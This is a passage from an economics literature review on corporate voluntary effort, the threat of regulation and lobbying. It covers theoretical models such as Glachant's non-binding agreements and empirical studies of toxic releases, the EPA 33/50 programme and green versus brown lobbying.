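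This makes forestalling look better than its reputation, but the comparison is with a political contest that already favours companies. Under Proposition 3, when consumers outnumber companies and the contest produces a law, the law requires less than would be best for everyone, partly because each member of a large public leaves the campaigning to others. Forestalling may come closer to the best level than the law would, or fall further short.

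### A law that may not pass

In the three-stage model, the public always wins some kind of law if it fights. But many bills fail, so other economists have modelled the threat of regulation as a probability.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) studies voluntary agreements, in which companies promise a government some effort in place of legislation. In its model, a law will pass with a fixed probability if there is no agreement. If a law would cost a company 10 and has a 60% chance of passing, its expected cost is 6, so the company should accept any agreement that costs less than that. The government may accept too, because an agreement guarantees some effort, while the law might not pass.

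Segerson and Miceli found that when there is only one company, there is always an agreement that suits both sides. A higher probability of legislation generally leads to more effort under the agreement, and if the probability is high enough, the effort may reach the best level for society. With several companies, free-riding makes an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that some companies may still take part while the rest benefit without contributing.

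There is no sudden drop in this model because the company can only accept the agreement or wait. It cannot spend money to make the bill less likely to pass. The hopeful result therefore comes largely from leaving out political resistance. In a later model, from 2003, Lyon and Maxwell allowed for lobbying in a simple way, by making the law less likely to pass the more it would cost the industry.

Many researchers nevertheless see promise in threats of regulation. Segerson's (2018) review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several who think voluntary approaches work best when a strong threat backs them.

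### Promises made to a legislature that takes money

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modelled the lobbying itself. A legislator wants to be re-elected, which takes both satisfied voters and campaign money. The legislator gives public welfare a weight w, between 0 and 1, and contributions a weight of 1 − w, so a legislator with a low w is easy to lobby. The company offers a larger contribution for a weaker law, just enough to compensate the legislator for the lost public welfare.

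A simple case shows how this works. Let effort B be worth B to the public and cost the company B²/2. The best level for society is 1, because beyond that another unit costs more than it is worth. An incorruptible legislator would require 1. With lobbying, Glachant's formulas give the following results:

- The law requires effort of w.
- The company's contribution is w(1 − w)/2.
- Complying with the law costs w²/2, so the law and the lobbying together cost the company w/2.

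Now suppose the company promises a regulator effort B to avoid the law. Most such promises are not legally binding, so if the company breaks its promise, the regulator can only ask the legislature for the law. That takes time, and companies care less about future costs than present ones. Let d be the weight the company gives to a future cost relative to a present one, so d is close to 1 for a patient company. The company keeps its promise only if B²/2 is at most d × w/2, which means B can be at most the square root of dw.

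The regulator can therefore get at most the square root of dw from a promise, while the law would bring w. The promise is better only if d, the company's patience, is greater than w, the legislature's honesty.

With d at 0.8, the results for four legislatures are:

| Weight on public welfare (w) | Effort the law requires | Company's contribution | Highest promise it would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
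| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.85 |

When the legislature is easy to lobby, the promise can be twice as demanding as the law, but it is still less than half as demanding as would be best. Lobbying weakens both the law and the promise, because a weak law is also a weak punishment for breaking the promise.

A researcher could not infer the company's influence from the size of its contributions. Contributions are highest at w = 0.5 and equal at 0.2 and 0.8, although the law is four times as strict at 0.8. The company spends little when the legislator cares little about welfare, because persuasion is cheap, and also when the legislator cares a great deal, because persuasion is so expensive that the company buys only a small change.

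If promises were legally binding, the company's patience would not matter. The company would accept anything up to the square root of w, which is always more than w, because an agreement would save it the cost of lobbying. The regulator could then always get more from an agreement than from the law. Glachant (2003) had found the same in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, which modeled lobbying differently, as a contest between the polluter and an environmental group.

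Without enforcement, a company has good reason to sign a promise it doesn't intend to keep, because at worst it faces the law later instead of now. In Glachant's 2004 model, the company will sign any promise, however demanding. The regulator doesn't know exactly how patient the company is, so it has to choose between a modest promise that the company will certainly keep and an ambitious one that it may break.

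The versions of Glachant's paper differ on when promises are the better choice. According to the 2004 abstract, a company's patience helps if the legislature is hard to lobby, but promises do better with an impatient company if the legislature is easy to lobby. Proposition 8 in the same paper conflicts with the abstract, because it makes agreements more likely when the legislature is easy to lobby and the company can be trusted to comply. In the 2007 journal version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant concluded that promises can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. The arithmetic above supports the 2007 conclusion, because a higher d makes a promise more credible whatever the legislature is like.

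These results assume that the regulator wants what is best for the public. Glachant mentions a model by Hansen in which the regulator is biased but the legislature is not. The company and the regulator can then prefer an agreement because it avoids a better law.

### Effort that weakens the threat

In most of these models, companies make voluntary efforts in response to the threat of regulation. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) examined how these efforts can also weaken the threat.

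In these models, the regulator can make a law more likely to pass by gathering evidence, answering objections about competitiveness and persuading legislators. This takes staff and time it could use elsewhere, so it stops when a slightly better chance of success is no longer worth the extra work. Suppose the ideal law would be worth 10 to the public. If companies do nothing, the regulator has 10 to gain. If they have already made improvements worth 6, the regulator has only 4 to gain and will work less hard, so the bill is less likely to pass.

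Whether this harms the public depends on what else the regulator can do. If legislation is the only option, companies' voluntary improvements leave the public better off. The regulator could still push just as hard for the bill, and if it failed, the public would at least have the voluntary improvements. A regulator who pushes less hard must have a better use for the time.

If the regulator can also negotiate an agreement, the result is reversed. The two sides always reach an agreement, because it saves the cost of legislating and removes the uncertainty. Its demands depend on how seriously the company takes the threat of a law. A company makes an effort beforehand only because it expects an easier agreement in return, so the public loses. Companies do this only when the regulator is a strong negotiator, since a weak one would give them an easy agreement anyway.

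Fleckinger and Glachant considered whether governments should therefore ban such agreements. A ban would help if the regulator negotiates badly and do harm if it negotiates well.

If the company can also lobby against the bill, the bill's chance of passing equals the public's stake divided by the sum of the public's and company's stakes. Voluntary effort reduces both stakes, but it still makes the bill less likely to pass because it reduces the public's stake proportionally more. This is because the early improvements are the most valuable to the public and the late ones are the most expensive for the company.

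If no agreement is possible, a company in this version first improves voluntarily to make the bill less urgent, then lobbies against it to make it even less likely to pass. It does both because the bill may fail. This is closer to what companies actually do than the either-or choice in the three-stage model.

The result depends on what the regulator's work affects. If it affects only how strict the law is, and not whether it passes, voluntary effort makes no difference to public welfare. In practice the regulator's work probably affects both, and Fleckinger and Glachant expect their main results to hold in that case.

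### Companies that want the rule

In the models described so far, every company would prefer to have no law. Grey (2018), in *Corporate Lobbying for Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluting company that invests in a cleaner technology and then lobbies for strict rules. The rules raise the costs of a rival that has not invested, and the first company takes some of the rival's customers.

Grey found that in some cases there would be no environmental protection without this lobbying. The company invests in the clean technology because it expects to win a rule that makes the investment profitable. Lobbying and voluntary effort are complements here, meaning they rise together, and on balance society gains. Grey uses the model to explain why some companies supported rules on ozone and greenhouse gases. DuPont fits the model only loosely, since its lead in replacements for CFCs was modest.

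The same company may also have a reason not to innovate. Puller (2006) studied industries with a few large firms, where a regulator may respond to a company's cheaper way of meeting a standard by making the standard stricter. This "ratchet" effect, as he called it, discourages innovation, while the chance to raise rivals' costs encourages it. Which is stronger depends on the size of the company's cost advantage. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government that wants cleaner technology sometimes does best to make a stricter rule possible rather than certain.

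*When Is Social Responsibility Socially Desirable?* (de Bettignies and Robinson, 2013) describes a less reassuring way for lobbying and voluntary effort to rise together. Its model is the only one here that includes employees. A company can hire a manager who cares only about pay, or one who also cares about the public. The second kind will accept lower pay for a job that involves preventing harm, because they know that if they turn it down, the company will hire someone who does more damage.

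If the government sets the best possible rule, a responsible manager has no harm left to prevent, so the company gains nothing by hiring one. If the rule is too weak, the manager can do some good and will accept lower pay for the chance, which gives the company an extra reason to lobby for a weak rule.

The mechanism is plausible for a company that attracts idealistic staff, but it requires them to believe that a worse person would otherwise have the job. The model also does not include employees who argue for regulation, who would be less useful to the company than those who only do careful work.

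### A fast-moving industry with few companies

These models were written mostly for established industries, where a factory's emissions change little from year to year. Several of their assumptions fail if the product changes quickly and only a few companies make it.

In the three-stage model, voluntary effort is binding. Maxwell and colleagues had in mind equipment built into a factory, or a contract that gives an environmental group the right to decide how a company cuts timber. A policy on how to test a product is much easier to abandon and may not suit next year's product, so the public has less reason to call off a campaign in return for it. Glachant's model fits this case better. The punishment for a broken promise may be several product generations away, so a company racing its rivals will probably give it little weight, which means a low d.

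The models also assume that the public can see and value what companies do. With a new technology, even specialists may not know how much a test or safeguard reduces the risk. If the public can't tell a useful measure from a cheap one that does little, companies can forestall a law with the cheap one, and the models' result that the public gains when companies forestall a law no longer holds.

Companies also can't count on organising costs staying the same, because an accident or a leaked document can suddenly make it much easier to campaign. Suppose that in the numerical example companies make 2 units of voluntary effort because the organising cost is 2.25, and then an accident reduces that cost to 1. The public will now fight, and total effort will be 5. The companies will pay 5 for that effort and at least 1 for lobbying, whereas they would have paid 5 altogether if they had waited and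 made no voluntary effort. Companies in an industry where surprises are common therefore have a reason to hold back on voluntary effort.

The most important assumption is probably that the public always gets a law if it fights. If the companies in the example had an even chance of stopping the law, a fight would cost them 3 on average: 1 for lobbying plus half of the 4 for compliance. They would then do at most 3 units voluntarily to avoid a fight. If they fought and won, the public would get neither a law nor voluntary effort, whereas in the original version the law brings 4 units.

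Companies also fight more than once, and they can reuse the lobbyists and alliances from a first campaign against the next bill. If lobbying cost them 0.5 in the second fight instead of 1, they would stop making voluntary effort at an organising cost of about 1.31 instead of 1.125. A failed bill could therefore make the next threat less effective, even if the public were just as determined.

Having few companies in an industry should make it easier for them to forestall regulation, because they can coordinate and each knows that its own conduct may decide whether the public campaigns for regulation. Maxwell and colleagues would let companies agree on voluntary limits, and knew of no American antitrust law against it. But the smog case of 1969 is a warning that companies can use meetings about such limits to agree to do less.

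But the three-stage model requires companies to be identical, and a few companies are unlikely to be. One may be ahead on safety and want a rule that burdens the others, as in Grey's model, while another may have the most to lose from any rule. Manzini and Mariotti found in 2003, according to Glachant, that when several companies negotiate an agreement together, the one that takes the hardest line largely determines the terms. A single unwilling company could therefore keep an agreement weak even if all its rivals were prepared to do more.

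Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary effort costs the same as effort required by law, but Segerson and Miceli point out that voluntary agreements can be cheaper because companies have more freedom in how they comply. That freedom is worth more where technology changes fast, since a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. Companies in such an industry may be willing to do more to avoid a law than in the example, provided they do not think they can defeat it for less.

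## Whether stronger threats have produced more voluntary effort: evidence from 1987 to 2019

In the three-stage model, companies do more voluntarily as campaigning gets easier for the public, up to a point where they may stop and fight regulation instead. Maxwell and colleagues tested the predicted increase in voluntary effort against the pollution records of American factories. Other researchers have asked whether companies keep the promises they make under pressure, and whether such promises weaken the demand for a law.

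### Conservation groups and toxic releases

Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of seventeen toxic chemicals in each American state from 1987 to 1992. Factories had to report these releases, but the economists describe the chemicals as unregulated at the time and therefore treated any reduction as voluntary. Total releases fell by 40%.

A national fall in releases can have many causes, so the researchers looked at whether releases were lower in states where the threat of regulation was stronger. They measured the threat by the number of people per 1,000 residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two conservation groups. A state with many members presumably has more people who dislike pollution, and those people already have an organisation that can campaign. The average was 2.2 members, with states ranging from 0.3 to 8.2. To allow for the size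 of each state's industry, the researchers divided releases by the value of goods shipped from the seven industries that released most of the chemicals.

Pollution can also affect membership, which complicates the comparison. People may join a group because of a dirty factory nearby, or people who care about the environment may avoid living near one. Maxwell and colleagues therefore first predicted each state's membership from other characteristics, including the share of residents with a degree and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote. They then compared releases with predicted rather than actual membership. A leak at a factory might bring the Sierra Club new members, but it wouldn't change how many people in the state have degrees.

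States with higher predicted membership released less. One more member per 1,000 residents was associated with an estimated reduction in releases per dollar of goods equal to about 5% of the average. The margin of error runs from almost zero to about 10%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the study seems to treat six years of figures from the same state as independent.

A second calculation, on how much each state improved between 1987 and 1992, gives firmer support. States with more members improved more, even after allowing for how dirty they were at the start. Each additional member per 1,000 residents was associated with an extra cut of about 11% of the average level.

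### What membership can and cannot show

Conservation groups can influence a factory without any prospect of a law, because their members are also its neighbours, customers and employees, and can complain to it directly. Investors may also influence companies. Maxwell and colleagues cite Hamilton, who found that companies in the public register of releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose stock fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Investors may have feared new rules, but they may also have expected lawsuits.

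The two-stage method works only if education and voting affect releases solely through membership, with the other variables held constant. This is doubtful because states with more graduates may have newer and cleaner factories, and states that vote Democratic may enforce existing laws more strictly. The prediction of membership also included a separate adjustment for California, which had about five more members per 1,000 residents than expected from its other characteristics. Anything else that made California's factories cleaner, such as its own state laws, could therefore look like an effect of membership.

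Differences in membership also explain only a small part of the 40% fall. With the other variables held constant, releases per dollar of goods fell each year by about 9% of the average. This general decline could be a response to a threat, since the register made campaigning easier everywhere, but better technology would produce the same pattern.

Montana was the only state where releases per dollar of goods did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising was still too difficult there, as the Anaconda copper company had dominated the state for much of the century. That fits the model, but one state with a few big industrial sites could differ from the rest for many reasons.

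### The untested collapse

The study does not test whether a very strong threat makes companies give up voluntary effort. Maxwell and colleagues raise the possibility that this happened in California, where the register could have made campaigning so easy that companies thought a law was inevitable. They fitted a straight line to all the states, which can show that releases fall as membership rises but not that they rise again where membership is highest.

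Fitting a curve would not have helped much, because few states had membership close to California's and any turning point would have depended on a handful of unusual ones. Releases are also the wrong measure for detecting a collapse in voluntary effort. In the model, companies that stop their voluntary effort end up with a law instead, so releases might hardly change. A researcher would need data on which cuts the law required and how much the companies were spending on lobbying, and the study has neither.

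Maxwell and colleagues cite Arora and Cason (1995), who found more voluntary pollution cuts in industries with many competitors than in industries that a few companies dominated. The number of companies may therefore matter, but not in the direction we would expect, since a few companies should find it easier to coordinate than many.

### How much the 33/50 programme achieved

The EPA's voluntary programme of 1991, named 33/50 after its goals for percentage cuts, targeted the same seventeen chemicals. The agency wrote first to the 600 companies with the largest releases and then to about 7,500 more. Roughly 1,300 joined, or one in six, but they accounted for over 60% of the releases in 1988.

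Vidovic and Khanna (2011) explain in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* that joining the programme committed a company to very little. A company did not have to set a numerical target, could drop out without penalty, and counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. In return it got a Certificate of Appreciation. The EPA announced that it had reached the 50% goal a year early, but it counted from 1988, so cuts companies had made before the programme existed helped meet the goal.

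Some of the later cuts were not voluntary either. Two of the seventeen chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, also destroy ozone, and governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol. The gap between the 42% fall in the seventeen chemicals and the 22% fall in the others from 1991 to 1994 therefore probably overstates the programme's effect.

Researchers who compared participants with other companies have disagreed about its effect. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that companies that joined reduced their releases significantly. According to Innes and Sam (2008), this effect vanished when Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, allowed for changes over time that affected participants and non-participants alike. (Neha Khanna worked with Vidovic, and Madhu Khanna with Damon.)

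Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined the programme, and tested whether plants that had made their own commitment cut releases more than those that had not. The parent company got the good publicity, so a plant gained nothing extra by committing. More polluting plants were more likely to commit, but commitment made no detectable difference to releases between 1991 and 1995. Vidovic and Khanna concluded that the cuts had happened for reasons unrelated to the programme.

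The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. A company that joined may have ordered cuts at all its plants, including those that never wrote to the EPA. The programme would then have reduced releases at both groups of plants, and comparing them would show no difference. Bi and Khanna, in an early version of *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), included plants whose parent companies had stayed out, and found that participating plants reduced their releases significantly more. But companies that joined may already have been planning to clean up, which is the problem Vidovic and Khanna were trying to avoid. The programme may have had some effect, but nobody has shown that it was large.

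Whichever of these comparisons is right, they are also weak evidence about the effect of threatened regulation. A federal rule would have applied to every company that released the chemicals, so companies that never joined had the same reason to reduce their releases. If the threat worked equally on all of them, participants would show no larger reductions than other companies.

Which plants joined is more informative. In two of the three earlier plant-level studies that Vidovic and Khanna review, plants were more likely to join if inspectors had visited them more often or penalised them under the Clean Air Act. Bi and Khanna also found that plants were more likely to join in counties that failed national air-quality standards, where they could expect stricter rules. But plants in states with more Sierra Club members were less likely to join.

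This complicates using membership to measure the threat, because Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases in those same states. One explanation, from Kim and Lyon (2011), is that a company that advertises a voluntary programme is more likely to be accused of greenwashing, or exaggerating its environmental record, where there are many campaigners. Companies in those states may have preferred to cut releases quietly. Some may have decided to fight instead, but none of these studies recorded lobbying, so we cannot tell whether any did.

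### Inspection and explicit threats

Short and Toffel studied companies' promises to police themselves. Under an EPA policy, a company could get lower penalties by looking for its own violations, reporting them and fixing them. A company can easily make such a promise without changing anything at the plant.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones improved after promising to regulate themselves. It separated two kinds of pressure that usually come together: how heavily regulators inspected a plant and its competitors, and whether the plant had made its promise under an explicit threat of punishment.

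Plants were more likely to keep their promises where inspection was heavy, but less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

One possible reason is that a manager who promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and the promise alone may achieve that. Frequent inspections continue after the promise, so they give the manager a reason to keep it. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an account of the research for general readers, Short adds that activists can also watch companies and "provide another set of eyeballs." But Salzman, another scholar Ruvinsky quotes, says there is plenty of evidence that severe penalties improve compliance.

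The result for explicit threats could partly reflect whom regulators chose to threaten. Short and Toffel examined past violations separately, but regulators often know more about a plant than is in its record. They probably threaten the managers they trust least, who might have broken their promises even without a threat.

Toffel and Short found in a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, that plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected these plants less afterwards. But when they divided the plants by past compliance, Toffel and Short found good evidence of improvement only among those with clean records, and no such effect among the plants with the most to improve.

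This is the best evidence here that coercion can lead to symbolic compliance, but the companies studied already had to obey the Clean Air Act and could not get rid of it by lobbying. These results suggest that an explicit threat without inspectors is a poor way to get companies to keep their promises, and a pending bill is usually that kind of threat. But it is uncertain whether the results apply to pending bills, because these plants feared being punished for breaking an existing law rather than having to obey a new one.

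### Voluntary effort as a way to stop a law

Maxwell and colleagues assumed that people campaign less for a law once companies have improved. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the three groups a company would most want to persuade. The conservation society Audubon helped them reach the activists.

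In an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explains that the researchers first asked people how much they supported various strict environmental rules, including a government ban on a use of plastic. They then examined how people responded to voluntary programmes by the affected companies. These programmes did much less than the rules would have done, but they made all three groups less inclined to seek the stricter rules.

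The result for activists is the most surprising, because they know the subject and have already taken a side. They may have preferred a modest improvement now to a long campaign for a ban they might not get. That would be reasonable, and the public behaves the same way in the three-stage model. But it also means a company can weaken its most committed opponents without fully meeting their demands.

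The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) evidently describes this work when it reports that voluntary efforts by 100% of an industry can reduce support for strict rules such as a complete ban on neonicotinoid insecticides. If one company stays out, a law is still useful for making that company do what its rivals already do, and the companies that joined might even welcome it. A single holdout can therefore spoil the tactic for everyone, so the others have a reason to press it to join, or to keep the programme easy enough that it will.

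Malhotra gives the e-cigarette company JUUL as an example of the tactic. JUUL restricted sales of its sweet and fruity flavours, by his account to prevent a ban on all sales in shops, or on all flavours including mint and menthol. In a table of safety measures this would count as voluntary effort, and it might have kept some teenagers from starting. But a researcher who found companies making more voluntary effort as a bill approached could not conclude that they had accepted the case for the bill, because they may have been trying to prevent stricter rules.

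Other experiments have had the opposite result. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. When people learned that companies had announced such practices, their support for a law requiring the same practice could go up, depending on their politics. A company's announcement may persuade people that the problem is real, especially people who distrust environmentalists.

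The two results may differ because Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than what the companies were doing, while the 2019 studies covered laws that required what companies had already agreed to do. People may think a voluntary programme makes a ban unnecessary and still see no harm in making the programme compulsory. If so, a modest pledge protects an industry from strict rules but makes it harder for the industry to argue against weak ones. The results may also differ partly because one company acting alone has a different effect from a whole industry acting together.

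All of these experiments measured opinions soon after people read about a company, without a campaigner telling them that its programme was a sham. But such criticism might not change much. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) surveyed 2,112 people in an experiment and found that their attitudes shifted, but their views on what the government should do changed only modestly. He concluded that short-run changes in public support for regulation are unlikely to restrain companies' conduct.

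## Whether companies that lobby do more or less voluntarily: studies from 2015 to 2026

The research on toxic releases left out lobbying, but since 2015 several groups of researchers have studied lobbying and voluntary effort together, mostly by matching American lobbying reports with records of companies' charitable giving, emissions, patents or sustainability commitments. They have often found that companies that lobby more also do more voluntarily. The meaning of this finding depends on what the researchers counted as voluntary effort and whether they could tell which side the lobbyists were on.

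### Charity as a measure of responsibility

Hadani and Coombes came closest to measuring a threat. In *Complementary Relationships Between Corporate Philanthropy and Corporate Political Activity* (2015), they followed companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1997 to 2004. When an industry faced more political uncertainty, its companies were more likely to combine charitable giving with political activity, beyond any tendency to do only one of them.

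The two researchers called this evidence preliminary. Political uncertainty can involve a possible subsidy as well as a possible regulation. Charitable giving is also a poor measure of safety effort, since a chemical company can pay for a concert hall without making its factory any safer.

Some charity is a form of lobbying. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied grants from 324 foundations attached to large American companies between 1998 and 2014. The researchers matched the issues each company lobbied on with the congressional committees that handled them, and then with those committees' members. Because members change committees, the researchers could compare a company's giving in the same district before and after the district's representative became more useful to the company.

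Giving to local charities rose when the representative gained a relevant committee seat, and fell for a while when a more junior member replaced a representative who left Congress. For example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 in 2010 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman on the Financial Services Committee, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees.

Donations to candidates from companies' political action committees followed the same pattern much more strongly. Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all of this campaign money was political. Charitable giving responded 6.3% as strongly to committee seats, so they estimated that about 6.3% of charitable giving was political. For all American companies in 2014, that would be $1.13 billion, equal to about 35% of federal lobbying spending.

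The estimate also assumes that a committee seat raises the value of charity and campaign money to the company by the same proportion. If a seat raises the value of campaign money by twice as much, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6%. On either figure, most corporate charity has some other purpose. But some of it is lobbying, which is part of the reason researchers who count charity as responsible behaviour will find that it rises with lobbying.

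### Emissions and climate lobbying

Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, looked at greenhouse gas emissions instead of charity. They studied 1,141 companies from 2006 to 2009, when Congress was debating a cap on carbon emissions. They estimated which companies lobbied on climate, and how much each spent, by searching federal lobbying reports for the two main bills and for words such as "climate".

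Among companies that lobbied, spending was lowest for those that emitted about 0.8 million tons a year and higher for those that emitted less or more, after allowing for size and industry. The chance that a company lobbied at all rose with its emissions.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, is the main example of a clean lobbyist. It spent about $27 million on lobbying in 2008, nearly twice as much as the far dirtier Southern Company. PG&E supported a cap on emissions, and in 2009 it left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed one. But PG&E emitted 4.26 million tons, putting it on the dirty side of the lowest point, and no utility that lobbied on climate emitted less than 0.9 million. So the clean end in the main calculation consists of companies in industries such as technology, insurance and the media.

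Delmas and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at the five most polluting industries, so the pattern is probably real. According to Bertrand and colleagues, Richter found something similar in 2016, with companies that had very good or very bad records on social responsibility lobbying more than those in the middle.

Emissions are still an awkward measure of voluntary effort. Delmas and colleagues think that emissions depend mainly on a company's existing equipment, management and markets, so a utility that inherited cleaner power stations can have low emissions without any recent effort. The researchers also had to infer which side each company was on from its emissions, and they could not count lobbying through trade associations. They counted all the spending in any lobbying report that mentioned climate as climate lobbying, which probably makes the totals too high.

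### Brussels and Washington

In *Beyond lobbying*, Bernhagen, Kollman and Patsiurko (2022) asked whether companies join voluntary schemes to support their lobbying. They examined whether 2,071 large corporations from 43 countries were taking part in two such schemes in 2013. Of these companies, 37% took part in the Global Reporting Initiative, which provides guidance on reporting environmental and social effects, and 24% had signed the UN Global Compact, a set of commitments on social and environmental conduct.

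Larger companies were more likely to join either scheme, and more likely to lobby in either Brussels or Washington. In general, similar characteristics predicted joining and lobbying, and the two patterns did not differ significantly in a formal test. The researchers take this as a sign that companies join the schemes for political reasons, but we would expect the same result if big, well-known companies simply do more of everything.

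Allowing for such characteristics, companies with a public affairs office in Brussels were about 26 percentage points more likely to have signed the Global Compact, with a margin of error from 18 to 33. In Washington, by contrast, among the 439 companies that already lobbied there, those that spent more were less likely to use the reporting scheme. The reported fall is a little under 8 points for each doubling of spending, but the printed formula uses natural logarithms, which would make it about 18 points, so the size of the effect is unclear.

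One explanation for the split is that European officials reward companies for joining. The European Commission has promoted such schemes since the late 1990s and has invited large companies to consider the Global Compact. A manager at a British financial company told the researchers that regulators had "a massively disproportionate influence" on sustainability practices. That influence could explain why 24% of companies based in the EU had signed the Compact, compared with under 11% of American ones.

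It explains the Washington result less well. American companies used the reporting scheme slightly more than EU companies did (37% against 32%), and Werner found in 2015 that a reputation for responsibility helps companies get access to policymakers in Washington. The choice of scheme does not seem to matter, because the results were broadly similar when the researchers swapped the two schemes.

Heavy lobbying might instead make voluntary schemes unnecessary, since a company that can pay for dozens of lobbyists may not need a good reputation to get a meeting with policymakers. At least among the biggest spenders, lobbying would then be a substitute for joining a scheme.

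The evidence for this is weak. Joining a scheme might itself affect how much a company lobbies, so the researchers estimated the effect of lobbying spending in Washington from whether a company was American and whether it was in aerospace and defence. This works only if nationality and industry affect membership only through that spending. But the researchers suggest that defence companies have less need for a reputation for responsibility, because they lobby mostly for contracts, subsidies and export permits. If so, defence companies would join less often however much they spent on lobbying.

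The two results most likely differ because they compare different groups. The Brussels figure compares companies that have an office there with those that do not, while the Washington figure compares heavy and light spenders among companies that all lobby. Even within one city, companies that lobby might be more likely to join a scheme than those that do not, while the heaviest spenders might join less often than the light ones. The researchers had no spending figures for Brussels, so the study cannot show whether Europe and America really differ.

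### Guessing which side a lobbyist is on

Because federal lobbying reports do not give a company's position, Kwon, Lowry and Verardo, in *Environmental lobbying, innovation, and the green transition* (2022, revised June 2026), tried to infer it from the lobbyists' own campaign donations. They reasoned that Democrats favour environmental rules much more than Republicans do, and that lobbyists mostly work with politicians from their own side. The method has three steps:

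1. They collected 37,171 federal lobbying reports on environmental subjects, which 1,130 listed companies had filed between 1999 and 2020.
2. They looked up the personal donations of the lobbyists named in each report. A lobbyist who had given more than 75% to Democrats counted as Democratic, and the same rule applied to Republicans.
3. If more than 75% of the lobbyists on a report were Democratic, they counted it as lobbying for environmental rules ("green"). If more than 75% were Republican, they counted it as lobbying against them ("brown"). They could ignore lobbyists with no clear leaning if more than half of those on the report had one.

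They could classify only 15,120 of the reports, and 57% of those were brown. They then grouped companies by their patents over the previous five years and compared the groups. The percentages below for green and brown lobbying are shares of all the years in which companies in each group lobbied on any issue.

| Companies that lobby | Lobbied green | Lobbied brown | Brown share of green and brown spending |
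|---|---|---|---|
| With green patents | 18.7% | 21.2% | 54.8% |
| With other patents only | 6.8% | 8.6% | 57.8% |
| With no patents | 9.1% | 11.6% | 57.0% |

Companies with green patents lobbied more both for and against environmental rules, and did each about equally often. Kwon and colleagues suggest that these companies patent clean technology in case strict rules arrive, and meanwhile lobby to protect their existing business.

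That is plausible, but the last column of the table is nearly the same for all three groups. An unreliable measure could also cause this, because putting many reports on the wrong side would make every group look closer to an even split than it was.

The main risk with this measure of green lobbying is that a company may hire a Democratic lobbyist to talk Democrats out of a rule. Kwon and colleagues tested for this by separating the years in which each party held more power. Companies with greener businesses did more green lobbying in both sets of years, so the measure must reflect something besides access to the party in power.

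Green lobbying averaged 3.8% of companies' lobbying spending when Democrats held more power and 2.1% when Republicans did. Some companies may have pushed harder for rules when the rules had a better chance of passing, but others may just have hired people who knew the politicians in power.

### Lobbying and later pollution

Kwon and colleagues also compared lobbying with factories' toxic releases, using the public register that Maxwell and colleagues had used for an earlier period. Companies that devoted a larger share of their lobbying money to the brown side released more afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between companies, went with releases 24% higher the following year, 22% higher in the second and 20% higher in the third. Green patents did not predict releases.

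Republican-leaning lobbying on other subjects did not predict releases either, so a company's general politics probably does not explain the result. But the first-year figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about 2% to 50%, and the third-year result is significant only at the looser 10% level. The estimates for green patents are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

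A more serious limit is that the study compares different companies in the same industry rather than following each company before and after it changed its lobbying. A company with an old, dirty factory will probably have high releases next year whatever its lobbyists do, and it also has the most to lose from a new rule. Brown lobbying may therefore be a useful warning of high releases, but the study gives no evidence that it made any company dirtier.

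Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024) got a more reassuring result with a similar method in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*. They looked only at climate lobbying, from 2001 to 2025, and relied mainly on donations by the companies' executives. In the May 2026 version of their paper, companies with more green innovation spent more on lobbying for climate rules, while companies with carbon-intensive businesses spent more on lobbying against them. Among electricity companies, those that depended on coal and gas lobbied more against climate rules, and those that relied heavily on nuclear power lobbied more for them.

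The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The table above similarly shows that companies with green patents were more likely than others to lobby for environmental rules, but also more likely to lobby against them.

Kwon and colleagues object that it is harder to tell from executives' donations when a company lobbies on both sides. This matters because, by their own measure, many of the biggest spenders on one side also spent money on the other. However, Leippold and colleagues checked their method against outside evidence and found that it agreed with the wording of those reports that revealed a company's position, and with assessments by InfluenceMap, an organisation that tracks climate lobbying.

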